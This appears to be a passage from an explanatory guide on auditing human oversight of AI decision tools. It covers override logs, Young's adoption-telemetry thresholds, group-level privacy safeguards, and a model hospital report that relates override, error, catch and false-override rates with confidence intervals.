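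Organisations may also want figures that make their oversight look real. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that the Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended or closed drivers' accounts through fully automated decisions. Uber has appealed. The notice doesn't mention override rates, but another company facing such a fine would have a reason to produce a log with some overrides in it.

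### Thresholds for adoption

Companies also want to know whether staff have made an AI tool part of their work. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes measuring this from usage logs in five stages. Using the tool in at least three different weeks counts as recurring use. The next stage requires six active weeks, several steps in at least 60% of sessions, and success in at least 55% of tasks. To reach the final stage, people must also use the tool in at least 90% of the weeks after their first use.

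Young states that nobody has validated these thresholds. The only test used simulated workforces, which Young designed alongside the thresholds, so it showed that the method could find the problems it was built to find. It also showed that a summary score can hide large differences in task success. Two of the simulated groups scored 49.9 out of 100, although one succeeded in about 70% of its tasks and the other in about 35%.

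A high adoption score is not evidence of oversight either. Young points out that a workforce would get the method's most favourable scores if it passed on more and more of the AI's output without reviewing it. To detect this, a log would have to record what happened to each piece of the AI's work, which Young categorises as completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden, escalated to a person, or abandoned.

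The healthy mix of these would depend on the product, since a system built to run alone should complete most of its work without review. Young hasn't implemented this part of the proposal. Many systems don't link a person's later correction to the AI's earlier output, and no published figures exist for setting a normal range.

### Privacy for the people in the log

An override log is also a record of how individual employees work. Young would report results only for groups of at least 50. Young argues that scoring individuals would turn the method into surveillance and destroy the trust that honest usage data depends on.

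Individual rates are often too imprecise to justify the intrusion of tracking each person. If someone overrode 5 of 100 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for their override rate runs from about 2% to 11%. A ranking of colleagues with similar rates would mostly reflect chance.

Group averages can hide the people who most need help, though, and some oversight duties require individual records. The ICO expects organisations to log how reviewers reached their decisions, and to be able to re-examine them if a reviewer has made serious mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to keep named records for investigating cases and complaints, and to limit who can open them. Managers would see figures for the group and, if it is large enough, how much its members vary, without names. Before logging starts, staff should know what the software records, how long the organisation will keep it, and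 whether it can count against them.

### A model report

The hospital manager could report her results like this:

| Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 500 of the 10,000 recommendations shown |
| Error rate | 6.9% (5.6% to 8.9%) | Review of 200 overrides and 400 acceptances, weighted |
| Catch rate | 58% (45% to 71%) | Same review |
| False override rate | 1.1% (0.8% to 1.4%) | Same review |
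| Catch rate for errors a competent person could have spotted | About 77% (too few cases for a useful interval) | Reviewers' judgement of what staff could have known |

She should also give the dates, the tool's version and the kinds of case, and explain what counted as an override. She should note that the denominator leaves out staff who had switched the tool off and problems the tool failed to raise.

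The first four rates have to fit the equation that links them, so any three determine the fourth. If the manager's figures didn't fit, she would know that she had made a mistake or mixed denominators. The strongest claim she can make depends on which of these figures she has:

| What she knows | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Staff caught at most 500 errors |
| Override rate and error rate | Staff caught at most 73% of errors and missed at least 185 |
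| Catch rate from seeded errors only | Staff notice errors of the kind planted |
| Catch rate and false override rate | Staff can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but the number of missed errors is unknown |
| All four rates | Staff caught about 58% of errors and missed about 285. If each case had one right answer, review prevented at most 300 more errors than it caused |
| All four rates and a judgement of which errors were detectable | Staff caught about 77% of the errors they could have been expected to catch |

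These are central estimates, so any sentence that a manager or regulator might quote should include the intervals. She could fairly write that staff caught between 45% and 71% of the tool's errors last year and rejected about one in a hundred of its correct recommendations. If the supplier then updated the tool, she would need a new audit before repeating the claim.
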